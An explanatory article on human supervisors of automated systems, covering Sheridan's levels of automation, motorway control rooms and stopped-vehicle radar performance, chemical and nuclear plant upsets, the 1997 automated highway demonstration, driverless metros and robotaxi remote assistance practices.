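# Human supervisors of automated roads, vehicles and factories: what they do and the expertise they need

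## What people do when they supervise automated roads and factories

In supervisory control, a computer controls a process from moment to moment while a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when something goes wrong. People do this work in motorway control rooms, operations centres for driverless taxis, chemical plants and power stations, and beside robots on production lines. Engineers call such a person a supervisor, meaning someone who oversees an automated system rather than staff.

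The term "supervisory control" comes from managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) drew this comparison in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, their report of a workshop that the US National Research Council held in 1983. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the workshop, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from him.

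Sheridan and Hennessy's report defines supervisory control in a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by repeatedly measuring through its own sensors and acting through its own machinery, with only general authorisation from the person. A motorway system that detects slow traffic, lowers the speed limit on the overhead signs and keeps measuring fits this sense. In the loose sense, the computer only translates the operator's instructions into actions. For example, an operator enters "debris, lane two" and the software works out which signs to light, but nothing checks whether the traffic slowed down. The two can look identical to the operator because everything passes through the same screen, and Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may not know which is happening.

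Unlike someone steering or turning valves, the supervisor of an automated system acts now and then rather than continuously, and the effort is mostly mental. Nobody can be aware of everything happening in such a system at once, partly because one person and one computer often supervise many separate automatic controllers. In the simplest case in the 1984 report, which has just one controller, a lift operator sees a passenger about to get in and presses the button that reopens the doors.

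### The five functions

Sheridan divides the work into five functions. Planning is deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. Teaching (called "instructing" in the 1984 report) is putting that plan into the computer. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation and making small changes to its set points, the target values that the controller holds, such as a temperature or a speed. Intervening is interrupting the automatic control to stop a task, deal with an emergency by hand or make a repair. Learning is working out from experience how to plan better.

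Suppose a road operator has to close one lane of a motorway overnight for resurfacing. The operator plans the closure by choosing the hours, the stretch of road and how far back the lower speed limit should begin, then teaches the signalling system by entering those times, lanes and limits. During the closure, the operator monitors the cameras and the queue, and perhaps lowers the limit a little further. If a lorry breaks down in the next lane, the operator intervenes by overriding the programmed signs, closing that lane too and sending a patrol. The next morning, the operator learns from the logs that the queue reached back past the last exit before the works, and so starts the warning signs one junction earlier for the next closure.

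In a factory, a technician might plan a shift so that the robots change grippers once instead of six times. The technician teaches a robot by loading its program and leading its arm through the positions it will repeat. Monitoring mostly means glancing at cycle times and reject counts, and occasionally adjusting the temperature of the glue. The technician intervenes by stopping the robot to clear a jam, and may learn over time that jams happen more often with parts from one supplier.

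Supervisors repeat these functions over different lengths of time. They move between monitoring and adjusting with little or no delay. Intervening leads back to teaching, which takes longer because someone has to give the computer new instructions after an interruption. Learning informs planning over the longest interval. A separate short statement by Sheridan in *Automation* lists six functions instead of five, with diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. This addition is useful because a person can know that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

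### How much the machine does

What is left for the supervisor depends on how much of the task the machine has. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In its usual short form it has ten levels:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
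2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it.
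10. It selects and carries out every action, and takes no input from the person.

The step from level five to level six is bigger than it looks, because the supervisor's silence now counts as consent instead of refusal. If the supervisor is on the phone to somebody else, the system waits at level five but acts at level six. From level seven upwards, the supervisor finds out only after the system has acted, if at all.

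*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, because a single level of automation for a whole system hides differences between its parts. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action, and each has its own level. A radar that spots stopped vehicles and alerts a control room automates most of the first two stages and almost none of the others, because a person still decides whether to close the lane and gives the command. An automatic emergency shutdown in a power station automates all four. The paper intended the split to help designers choose what to automate and how far. This choice matters because automation, in the paper's words, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

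The stages follow a simple model of how people process information, which researchers still find useful. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, reduce it to sensing, planning and acting, and use it to compare a remote human operator with a vehicle's software. They concede that it leaves out much of how people think. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in a reply to Kaber, another automation researcher, agreeing that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems and that this leaves a frustrating gap between prediction and real life. The levels and stages are therefore safer to use for describing who does what than for predicting how well it will go.

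### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate about supervisors concerns their relation to "the loop", the cycle of measuring and acting that controls the process. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), by a NASA researcher who studies pilots and air traffic controllers, distinguishes three positions. People are in the loop when they control the machine directly, like a driver changing gears in rush-hour traffic. They are out of the loop when they have no control of the machine, and sometimes no feedback from it either, like somebody asleep after setting the timer on a coffee maker. In between, people on the loop only make sure that the automation does what its designers meant it to do, but must be able to intervene if it fails.

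Barshi considers being in the loop easy if the machine is well designed, and being out of the loop easy if nobody needs to care what the machine does, but being on the loop is tricky. Someone who had to supervise the coffee maker all night would need a display of its current state. They would also need to know every state in the sequence, when each change is due and what could prevent it, and might want an alarm set for just before each change. Airliners have roughly this arrangement, with a display of the automation's current mode and long training for pilots in the sequence of modes. It does not always work, and Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. It probably strayed in part because the pilots had not recognised that the aircraft was still in "heading" mode and had never switched to "navigation".

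Researchers worry about the supervisor who is officially on the loop, sitting at the desk, but has lost track of the process because the automation has been running it. A supervisor can be out of the loop to a greater or lesser degree. In an article for air traffic controllers, the aviation safety site SKYbrary treats staying in the loop as a question of which level of automation to use.

### Four workplaces

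Seven regional control centres manage traffic on England's main roads round the clock, according to National Highways' *Customer service and operations*. Their operators set signals for incidents, roadworks and congestion, take calls from the public, talk to the emergency services and recovery firms, and send out traffic officers, who number more than a thousand. *Highway Network Operations*, a guide from the World Road Association (PIARC), lists the information a highway control room receives: phone calls, social media posts, camera pictures, automatic alerts from roadside detectors, police messages and patrol reports.

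On English motorways that have no hard shoulder, radar also alerts operators to stopped vehicles. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports a 2025 test in which National Highways checked the radar against 24 hours of camera footage from each of 25 stretches of road. The radar detected 786 of the 926 vehicles that stopped, or 85%, and took an average of 16.2 seconds to raise the alert. Operators could learn of the other 140 only by some other route, and about 5% of the radar's alerts were false. Early alerts can help operators respond much sooner. IHMCL's *ATMS Training* (2024), a set of slides from an Indian highway management company, allows six to eight minutes to get a patrol vehicle moving after a phone call from the public, but about one minute when an operator sees the incident on camera or gets an alert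 from the camera. CEDR, the association of European road directors, warns that too many false alarms would reduce this benefit.

Staff in a fleet's operations centre may be thousands of miles from the vehicles they deal with. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, had about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). All must hold a driving licence and pass checks on their driving history, criminal record, drug use, colour vision and spatial recognition. They oversaw some 3,000 cars, with about half the agents in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The agents mostly answer requests from the automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within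 stated conditions. In a confusing spot, the system requests information or approval but keeps doing the driving itself, which the industry calls remote assistance. A specially trained team in the United States handles collisions, police officers and tow trucks. Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that only this team could move a stopped vehicle. Fleet centre staff may also talk to passengers and dispatch cars.

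In the control room of a refinery, chemical works or power station, console operators watch displays of temperatures, pressures and flows. A shift leader works with them, and field operators walk the plant with radios. The automation makes the routine adjustments, and the people handle alarms, start-ups and anything else out of the ordinary. They rely mainly on alarms, along with trend lines, laboratory results and calls from the field. Sheridan and Hennessy describe how nuclear plants divided the work in the early 1980s. In an extreme emergency, electronics triggered the safety systems, such as the injection of coolant at high pressure, and the operators took the follow-up actions. The operators managed less threatening, less clear-cut failures entirely themselves. The reason given at the workshop was that people coped far better outside the routine than any computer of the day, partly because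 nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such situations.

A robotic production line may have no control room. Its basic unit is the cell, which is one or more robots with their tools inside a guard, doing one job. An operator typically looks after several cells, feeding and clearing them, with maintenance technicians on call and an engineer who writes the programs. The operator learns of problems from a coloured lamp on a post, a fault code on a panel, a reject bin that fills too fast, a neighbouring station with nothing to work on, or an odd noise. Unlike the fleet agent, the operator can walk up to the machine and look at it. This is a great advantage, but people also get hurt doing it.

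### One fault from start to finish

A hypothetical example of an ordinary fault shows what intervening involves. A robot takes plastic housings off a conveyor and sets them in a fixture, where another tool drives in four screws. One housing arrives tilted. The gripper pushes it down at an angle, the housing jams in the fixture, the motor reaches its force limit and the robot stops.

Somebody has to detect this, which is easy here because the lamp turns red. If the gripper had cracked the housing and kept working, the first sign might have been a customer complaint.

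Next the operator judges how urgent the problem is, considering whether anybody is inside the guard, whether anything will overheat or spoil, and how soon other machines will have to stop. If the conveyor brings a housing every twelve seconds and has room for twenty more, the machine upstream will also have to stop in four minutes.

The operator then stabilises the cell, keeping the problem from getting worse before trying to understand it. They pause the feed and, before opening the guard, lock off the power and release the air pressure, because an air-driven gripper can still close on a hand after the robot has stopped.

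Diagnosis begins only now. The panel shows only a symptom, "position not reached". The cause could be a badly moulded housing, a worn locating pin, a misaligned gripper or a faulty sensor that fails to detect a correctly placed part. The operator looks through the last few rejects, finds the same scrape on each, and suspects the pin.

A supervisor can clear the jam by pulling out the housing, but must replace the pin to correct the fault. A production target makes it tempting to only clear the jam, and the cell then jams again an hour later.

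Restarting the cell takes care because the controller's memory still shows a part in the gripper and a half-finished cycle, although the cell is empty. The operator has to reset that record, return the arm to its home position at low speed and run one slow cycle before restarting the conveyor. Finally, the operator reports what happened, how long the line was stopped and which part failed. Without this report, the next shift doesn't know about the fault, and nobody thinks to check the same pin in the other cells.

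The order of the stages can change, and a machine can take over some of them. A motorway operator who sees a stopped car closes the lane first and finds out later whether the car has a flat tyre or the driver has had a heart attack. In 1980s nuclear plants, automatic systems did the first stabilising in an extreme emergency, and operators did much of what followed. A driverless taxi that pulls over and asks for help has detected its own problem and may have stabilised it too. Much of the disagreement about supervisors is over which stages people should keep doing.

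### The problem, and three answers to it

The more reliably an automated system runs, the less its supervisor has to do between faults. When a fault does occur, it may well be one that the designers did not foresee, since they would have automated the response to the others. A person who has been watching a quiet display for hours must then notice the fault, work out what the process was doing, and act with skills they may not have used for months. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed how automation may expand the problems with human operators rather than eliminate them. Barshi borrows a phrase from the researchers Dekker and Woods for the worst kind of machine, "strong, silent, and wrong", and asks designers to get rid of at least the silence. Barshi also recommends that supervisors practise "proper paranoia", the habit of remembering that a very reliable machine may do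 something unexpected at any minute.

Engineers, regulators and researchers have drawn three conclusions from this about the human role. The first is that the supervisor should be a trained operator, ready to take over at short notice, so the effort should go into training, displays and alertness. The second is that no system should depend on such readiness, so the machine should first bring itself to a safe state, in which it has stopped or reduced its operation and the risk is acceptable, and then call on a person who has time to think. The third is that people cannot stay ready just by watching, so they should keep part of the control task as their everyday work. Car designers face a version of this choice, because the driver and the automation can either work the controls together or hand control back and forth. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer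 and Abbink, 2022) debates these two options.

These views rest on different guesses about people and machines, and evidence can test many of them. Do supervisors notice when an automated system fails without raising an alarm? Can they understand the failure and act in the seconds or minutes they have? How many machines can one person supervise? What do supervisors need to know, and do they retain that knowledge if they rarely use it? When a supervisor's judgment conflicts with the machine's output, one party must have the final say and one must be responsible for the outcome, and they may not be the same. If AI comes to diagnose faults and recover from them as well as people do, it is unclear how much of the supervisor's job will remain.

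## The first view: a trained operator must be ready to take over

Engineers who want a trained person standing by argue first that somebody has to deal with faults the designers did not foresee. They don't usually claim that people control machines better than computers do. Knee and Schryver, who worked on advanced control systems for nuclear reactors at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made this case in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration* (1989). They accepted that designers could leave people out of fairly simple processes. In complex, changing ones, they wrote, "the human element will necessarily remain as a vital system constituent", at least until full automation became more feasible.

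A second argument is that stopping some processes does not make them safe. Just after a nuclear reactor shuts down, radioactive decay still produces about 6% of the reactor's full heat. A day later, a large reactor still gives off enough heat to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour, and a person or an automatic system has to keep replacing that water. Similarly, a vehicle that stops on a motorway becomes a hazard.

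The third argument is that people can improvise, though the evidence for this is less reassuring. Knee and Schryver cite the psychologist James Reason, who found that serious incidents tend to be new to the plant, and that crews who return it to a safe state generally do so through luck and laborious effort. They also cite an estimate that human error played some part in 70–90% of major accidents in aviation, process plants and power generation. That estimate covers only accidents, so it leaves out the times an operator caught a fault before it caused one. Still, the argument for improvisation requires only that people sometimes succeed where the automation has no response, not that they do so reliably.

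Knee and Schryver also describe a study in which technicians diagnosed faults in machinery with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. When the technicians only gave the program information or followed its directions, technician and program together performed worse. The technicians still had to help the program with problems it was not designed to handle, and their passive role left them poorly prepared to do so. On the first view, an operator must therefore follow the process and understand it.

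### An upset in a plant

Plant engineers use the term "upset" for a disturbance that the automatic controls fail to correct. Suppose a chemical reaction is giving off heat in a stirred vessel, and the pump that supplies its cooling water stops. The console operator sees the temperature line bend upwards on the overview screen. The controller has already opened the cooling valve fully to compensate, so it can do nothing more. Alarms follow for low water flow and then for high temperature. The operator checks the pressure, which should also be rising if the vessel is really heating up. If only one thermometer reading has changed, that thermometer may be broken.

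The first actions make sense whatever stopped the pump. The operator cuts the feed of the reacting chemical and starts the standby pump. The shift leader stays back from the controls to keep the whole unit in view, and sends a field operator to look at the failed pump by a route that avoids the vessel. Someone calls the neighbouring units, because the chemical that no longer enters the vessel has to go somewhere else.

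The crew must then decide whether to hold the process steady at a lower rate or shut it down. Holding it steady avoids a restart, which takes the plant through temperatures and flows at which it rarely runs. A well-run plant sets the limits in advance. The crew shuts down if the temperature passes a set limit, if the standby pump has not lowered it within a set number of minutes, or if nobody can explain the instrument readings. The last rule takes discipline, since a puzzled crew naturally wants more time. If the temperature rises further above the crew's limit, a separate system shuts the plant down automatically. After a shutdown, the vessel still holds unreacted chemical, so the crew has to keep cooling and stirring it. The shift leader calls maintenance and the manager on duty. If anything has escaped, the shift leader also calls the site's emergency team, the fire service and the regulator.

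Nuclear crews follow stricter procedures. After an automatic shutdown at a typical American pressurised-water plant, the operators check that the control rods have gone in, the turbine has stopped and the emergency electrical supply is live. They also check whether the emergency cooling has started or needs to. One person reads the steps aloud while another carries them out and reports back. Since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the procedures have allowed crews to act on symptoms, such as a falling water level, without first identifying the fault. This is the industry's main way of handling unforeseen faults. It also slightly weakens the case for human operators, because a computer could follow many of the same steps. The crew is most valuable when the readings contradict each other or the procedure doesn't fit the situation.

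### A stopped car on a motorway

Motorway operators deal with smaller upsets many times a day. Before English motorways had radar to detect stopped vehicles, control rooms relied heavily on someone reporting them. Nargis Begum died in a crash involving a stationary car that 153 drivers had passed without reporting it, according to the coroner's *Nargis Begum Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2025). One witness had talked about calling but assumed that the motorway's cameras would detect the car. But ordinary cameras don't raise an alarm, and nobody can watch them all. On motorways with no hard shoulder and no radar, incidents took an average of 17 minutes to discover, according to an analysis of camera footage cited in *Response Current Practices* (James, Sharpe and Cornwell, 2021).

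James and colleagues describe how the control room at Bedford, which covers the northern half of the M25 around London, currently handles stopped vehicles. When the radar detects one, an alarm sounds and a window shows the location and the nearest cameras. Electronic signs before the obstruction automatically change to "report of obstruction". The operator acknowledges the alert and turns a camera towards the location. If a vehicle has stopped there, a colleague lowers the speed limit and closes the lane with a red X. The target is to do this within three minutes of confirmation.

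A dispatcher can send traffic officers before the camera check is finished. The officers' target is to arrive within ten minutes, and a maintenance crew's, if one is needed, is twenty. The officers run the scene, but the emergency services take charge if someone has died or suffered life-changing injuries, or if there may have been a crime. The operator reopens the lane once the officers have moved the vehicle to a safe place, and the log stays open until the vehicle has left the network.

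This arrangement gives the machine the action that does little harm if it is wrong and leaves the riskier one to a person. A needless warning sign mildly annoys drivers, but a needless lane closure can cause a queue, and the back of a queue is also dangerous. James and colleagues found that operators in England choose from pre-written sign messages and do not depart from the procedure. Police officers told them that the police often take a more flexible approach, which may not fit that procedure. The people in this control room mainly check and coordinate.

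All of this depends on the quality of the alerts. National Highways' *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades* says the company finished fitting radar to its existing motorways without hard shoulders in September 2022. Three months later, the company's monitor, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), published results showing that the radar had missed all three national targets. About three in four alerts were false. ORR's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* warned that false alerts gave operators extra work, could erode their confidence and might lead them to miss real alerts.

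| Year of results | Stopped vehicles detected | False alerts | Average time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | at least 80% | under 15% | 20 seconds or less |
| 2022 | 67.5% | 74.8% | 47.6 seconds |
| 2023 | 89% | 6% | 12.2 seconds |
| 2024 | 86% | 6% | 12.9 seconds |
| 2025 | 85% | 5% | 16.2 seconds |

The jump between 2022 and 2023 followed software fixes, including a filter for vehicles standing in queues. National Highways also changed how it tested the radar, so the two years are hard to compare. ORR asked for proof that the fixes had worked, and its *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* reports that results at three trial sites improved under both the old method and the new one. The improvement was therefore real, even if it is overstated in the table. ORR staff who visited a control room also saw far fewer false alerts than a year earlier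 and watched operators bring a stopped vehicle into view within a few seconds.

The newer figures come from a minority of the alerts. In 2023, National Highways left out 3,286 of 3,850 alerts because it could not confirm every detail from the recorded footage. Often the camera was pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. Local results are also weaker than the national ones. In the 2025 tests, 13 of the 75 local measurements missed their targets, according to the Office of Rail and Road, and one section of the M1 has now missed the detection target three years in a row.

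Improving radar detection beyond the targets would reduce the risk only slightly further. In National Highways' own risk model, which ORR reviewed, radar that meets the targets cuts the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by an estimated 51.8%, and raising the detection rate to 85% increases the cut only to 53.1%. Much of the remaining risk must come from other causes, such as the delay before the lane closes and drivers who ignore the red X. Traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to arrive in December 2025, comfortably within the target. But on the M20, more than half of the stops confirmed in testing had lasted less than 135 seconds. A patrol cannot help in a stop that short, so any protection has to come from the signs and the control room.

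The equipment also fails. The Office of Rail and Road counted 280 outages on motorways without hard shoulders in 2025, of which 207 were power cuts and 73 were system outages. Some affected no roadside equipment, but on 2 April 2025 an outage disabled every camera in the country outside two tunnels. It lasted three and a half hours and later disabled the emergency telephones too. In June, a power cut on the M25 disabled radar, queue detection, signs and cameras along about 1.3 km for more than 33 hours. In both cases, National Highways reduced speeds and sent out extra patrols.

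### The same job in seconds

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle while the automated driving system drives, and takes over if it is about to do something dangerous. The job is like a control-room operator's, but with almost no time to respond. The motorway radar takes an average of 16 seconds to raise an alert, and a car at 30 mph travels more than 200 metres in that time. The safety driver cannot call a colleague or look for a better camera angle. Often there is no alarm either, because the software cannot warn of a pedestrian it has failed to recognise.

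The safety driver therefore has to keep comparing what the car is doing with what a careful driver would do. If a careful driver would already be braking for the crossing ahead and the car is not, the safety driver brakes. When the driver takes over early, the engineers do not see how the software would have handled the situation, but they can estimate it afterwards by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator. The engineers also diagnose the problem, which a plant crew may spend hours doing itself. The driver only has to detect the problem and take the first action, but both require constant attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away.

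### What the view requires, and what it costs

Those who hold this view think a human fallback requires more than an operator's presence. One requirement is enough staff to handle difficult periods as well as ordinary ones. The Bedford control room has nine to twelve operators by day and five at night, under one team manager, and brings in more when it expects severe weather or a planned equipment outage. Still, James and colleagues report that jobs such as posting on social media may not get done on time during a major incident.

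The operators also need alarms they can read and believe. ORR matched alarms to warning signs in two control rooms over two 24-hour periods and counted 1,719 alarms, averaging more than 400 per room per day. At the 2022 false-alert rate, most of the work of responding to them would have been wasted. To limit the number of alarms, the system suppresses stopped-vehicle alerts when traffic slows to 40 mph or less.

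The operator also needs practice. The road authorities that James and colleagues interviewed in England, Scotland, Austria and the Netherlands all train new operators before they start, then give them mentors and regular refresher courses. Nuclear crews rehearse emergencies in full-size replicas of their control rooms. Finally, the operator needs the authority to stop the system without first asking someone who is responsible for output. In American nuclear plants, reactor operators have this authority when they judge that the reactor's safety is in danger. A motorway operator's authority is narrower. If a member of the public reports a stopped car, the operator cannot close the lane until a camera has confirmed it.

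An obvious objection is that this is expensive and that organisations often fall short. In a 2022 letter on patrol response times, ORR noted that National Highways was struggling to recruit in some regions. In its 2023 assessment, ORR found that the company had fixed only 65.4% of radar faults within its 48-hour limit. Message signs were available 89.1% of the time in December 2025, against a target of 95%, and a programme to renew ageing roadside equipment was running more than a year late. *National Highways bins smart motorway camera upgrade* (Ames, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend £46 million replacing existing cameras but has no plans to upgrade them, although the government's road strategy expects an upgrade.

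Knee and Schryver reply that the design process is at fault, because designers tend to automate whatever they can automate cheaply and hand the rest to the operator, with little thought about whether it adds up to a job a person can do. They want designers to plan the human role as deliberately as any other part of the system. English motorways offer some support for this. False alerts fell sharply within a year once ORR pressed National Highways on them, and the company says it has met its patrol target every month since September 2022. When the sign-control system and the radar both failed for two hours one February morning, the company sent traffic officers to the most dangerous stretches, according to the news report *National Highways apologises after smart motorways go offline for two hours*.

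The reply is less convincing when one failure disables both the automation and the operator's view of the road, as in the M25 power cut. Patrols helped there because they did not depend on the same equipment, so a standing fallback needs an independent way to see and act. Its cost also depends heavily on the number of machines. A few operators per shift are a small expense for a refinery or a power station, but a robotaxi company with a trained driver in every car would save nothing on drivers' wages, so it has a strong reason to look for another kind of fallback.

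## The second view: the machine makes itself safe and people help on request

On the second view, a machine should reach a safe state by itself, and designers should never count on a person to rescue it within seconds. Once the machine is safe, people supply whatever it still needs, such as an explanation of an odd scene, permission to do something unusual, or a tow truck. Robotaxi companies now rely on this idea, but engineers had worked out much of it by the 1990s for motorways on which private cars would drive themselves.

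### The automated highway

In 1991, the US Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, with a first road or test track running by 1997. The department set up a consortium in 1994 whose nine core members included General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California at Berkeley. It gave them three years to stage a public demonstration and seven to specify a system for the country to build, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998). The aim was "hands-off, feet-off" driving, which backers hoped would fit more cars into each lane and prevent crashes. One malfunction study for the Federal Highway Administration predicted large safety gains from "removing the driver from the loop".

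The demonstration ran from 7 to 10 August 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 north of San Diego, according to The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997), a press release from the consortium. In one exhibit, eight Buick LeSabres drove as a platoon, a string of cars that travel close together under computer control. They kept 6.5 metres apart at up to full highway speed and steered by magnets in the road surface. Each car combined its own radar with radio messages, received 50 times a second, about the other cars' speed and acceleration. One car left the platoon, cruised for a mile in the next lane and rejoined at the back.

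The close spacing was meant to relieve congestion. A platoon of eight cars, with 6.5 metres between cars and 60 metres of clear road before the next platoon, takes up about 146 metres. Traffic at 65 mph covers that distance in five seconds, so one lane could carry about 5,700 cars an hour. *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*, a fact sheet from California PATH, the Berkeley programme that designed the platoon, lowers this estimate to 4,300 to allow for cars joining and leaving. A lane of cars with human drivers carries about 2,000 an hour.

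At this spacing, a driver could not serve as a fallback. If one car braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, and the car behind did not slow down, the gap would close in under 1.4 seconds. A driver reading a newspaper, as a PATH engineer did for a photograph in the fact sheet, would probably still be looking up. The designers argued that close spacing also made crashes milder, because the cars would collide before their speeds differed much. That argument is stronger for the one-metre gaps that some of them had in mind, where the same failure would cause a collision at about 8 mph, compared with about 21 mph at 6.5 metres.

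The platoon's designers therefore kept the driver "locked out of control", as Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997) write in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*. Drivers who wanted to steer had to ask, then wait until the system had moved the car out of the platoon and the automated lane. Thorpe and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had built a rival exhibit of cars and buses that drove themselves separately and could share lanes with ordinary traffic. Because these vehicles kept wider gaps, their drivers could override the automation at any time, as with cruise control, and the steering motors were deliberately weak enough for a person to overpower.

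The cars in the platoon were supposed to handle most equipment failures without human help. If the radio link failed, some of the gaps between cars would widen to as much as 15 metres. If a car's whole computer failed, the car behind would detect that its messages had stopped. The design otherwise excluded the driver, but the system would tell the driver to intervene after one of the worst faults, the failure of an actuator (a device that works the steering, throttle or brakes).

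Engineers at Delco, an electronics company in the consortium, had already met this difficulty on paper. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Malfunction Management and Analysis* (1994), they listed about 70 things that could go wrong and sorted the immediate responses into five plans:

- The car moves to a breakdown lane.
- It makes an emergency stop in its own lane.
- It leaves at the next suitable exit.
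- It makes an emergency stop, and the driver then steers it to the breakdown lane.
- It slows down if necessary and stays in lane past a damaged stretch of road.

The entry for the driver is mostly "No action". The driver took over only after the car had stopped, or when there was no hurry. Delco's reasons were that drivers react slowly and had a record of overreacting to burst tyres even though they had been steering all along. The engineers left open whether a person might be better than the sensors at noticing, say, an animal about to jump into the road.

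The engineers also scored how well each plan would work. The safety score was 8 times the severity of the demands on the driver plus 9 times the severity of the damage, each rated from 0 to 10. A dead engine scored 9, since the car could coast to the breakdown lane. Jammed steering scored 72. In the design that controlled cars from the roadside, the failure of a roadside computer with no backup scored 98. The engineers intended these numbers only for ranking. The plans worked for faults that left the car able to steer and brake, but Delco had found no adequate backup for steering. A machine can make itself safe only with the parts that still work, so the second view depends on expensive duplicates of vital parts.

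The programme ended soon after the demonstration because the Department of Transportation withdrew its money in favour of products nearer to sale, such as collision warnings. The Transportation Research Board's review committee, which included Thomas Sheridan, agreed with the decision. It thought seven years was too short to solve the technical and social problems, and objected that the consortium had to both promote automated highways and judge them impartially.

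### Metros without drivers

Railways had an easier version of the problem and solved it earlier. Lille in France has run a metro without drivers since 1983, and Vancouver, Copenhagen and Paris, among others, followed. If a train loses contact with the control system, it brakes. For most faults, a stopped train is safe, because signals keep the next train out of the stretch of track behind it, and fences, platform doors or intrusion alarms protect the line from people.

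The driver's other duties went to two groups of staff. People in the control centre watch the line, adjust the service, answer passengers on the intercom and restart trains remotely. Roving crews normally help passengers and check tickets. When a train is stranded, they go out to it, open a covered panel at the front and drive it to a station. The design allows for the time they may take to arrive.

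Passengers may not stay on a stopped train. In July 2014, two failures within a week stranded trains in Vancouver, and some people forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track. Stopping is also the wrong response to some emergencies. A train that catches fire in a tunnel should normally carry on to the next station, where people can get out. So even on a closed track, designers have to know what has gone wrong before they can say which state is safe.

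### A request for help

A robotaxi does not run on a fenced track, and it meets situations that its software cannot interpret. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked companies that run driverless vehicles how their remote staff handle these situations. Seven companies replied, and all of them handle a request for help in much the same steps, though the details differ.

The automated driving system sends staff a request for help when it meets something ambiguous. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of an unusual road closure for Aurora's driverless lorries. Motional's cars first stop safely, then send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. Waymo's cars keep driving while they wait, and may send a request even when the software could continue with confidence. The staff don't watch for trouble themselves, so Waymo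 rejects a common comparison with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight for its whole journey.

**Assignment.** Waymo's software sends the request to an available agent certified for that type of question, and the agent's account gives access only to the tools for that type. Tesla's operators work from a queue and cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

The easiest requests to answer include checking whether a car is empty or clean. A harder one is suggesting a path around an obstacle. May Mobility's staff mostly approve or suggest manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. At Waymo, the exchange takes seconds on average, and the software usually resolves the problem itself before an agent answers.

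The vehicle's software compares the agent's advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, and can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's published videos, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room. The agent then proposes that the car rejoin the road, and it does.

When the exchange ends, the system logs it and the agent returns to the pool. An Aurora lorry should do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its request for help. If Motional's staff cannot solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it.

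The check catches advice that would cause a collision with something the sensors can detect. It is weaker when the advice is about how to interpret a scene, such as whether a school bus is letting children off, the issue in a case in Austin, Texas. The vehicle requests help because its software cannot reliably interpret the scene, so the software is also poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

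It is also unclear how often vehicles need help. Markey asked for the rate of requests, but none of the seven companies gave one. Waymo and May Mobility called it confidential. Motional's letter shows how the work changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These percentages don't show whether the total number of sessions has fallen.

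### Who may move the vehicle

The companies differ most over whether a distant person may ever drive.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving | If no answer comes or the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | None, but staff could prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | The car looks for a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | None | The car can pull over by itself |
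| Aurora | Give information or advice | The design does not allow it | The lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Tesla did not say |

Zoox, the Amazon-owned maker of a robotaxi without a steering wheel, wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. Aurora argued that its ban on remote driving also improves security, since an intruder could not steer a lorry that accepts no remote steering commands.

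Tesla allows remote driving only after staff have tried everything else. The operator can take control at no more than 2 mph, and the car's software has to permit it. (Elsewhere in the same letter, Tesla wrote that the car has to be stationary.) Tesla's reason for allowing remote driving is that a car stuck in a bad place would otherwise have to wait for the emergency services or a Tesla employee to move it.

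Waymo wants to solve the same problem but does not call its method remote driving. If a car stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a trained agent could prompt it to move slowly forward a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it was fully on the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that it had never used this tool outside training.

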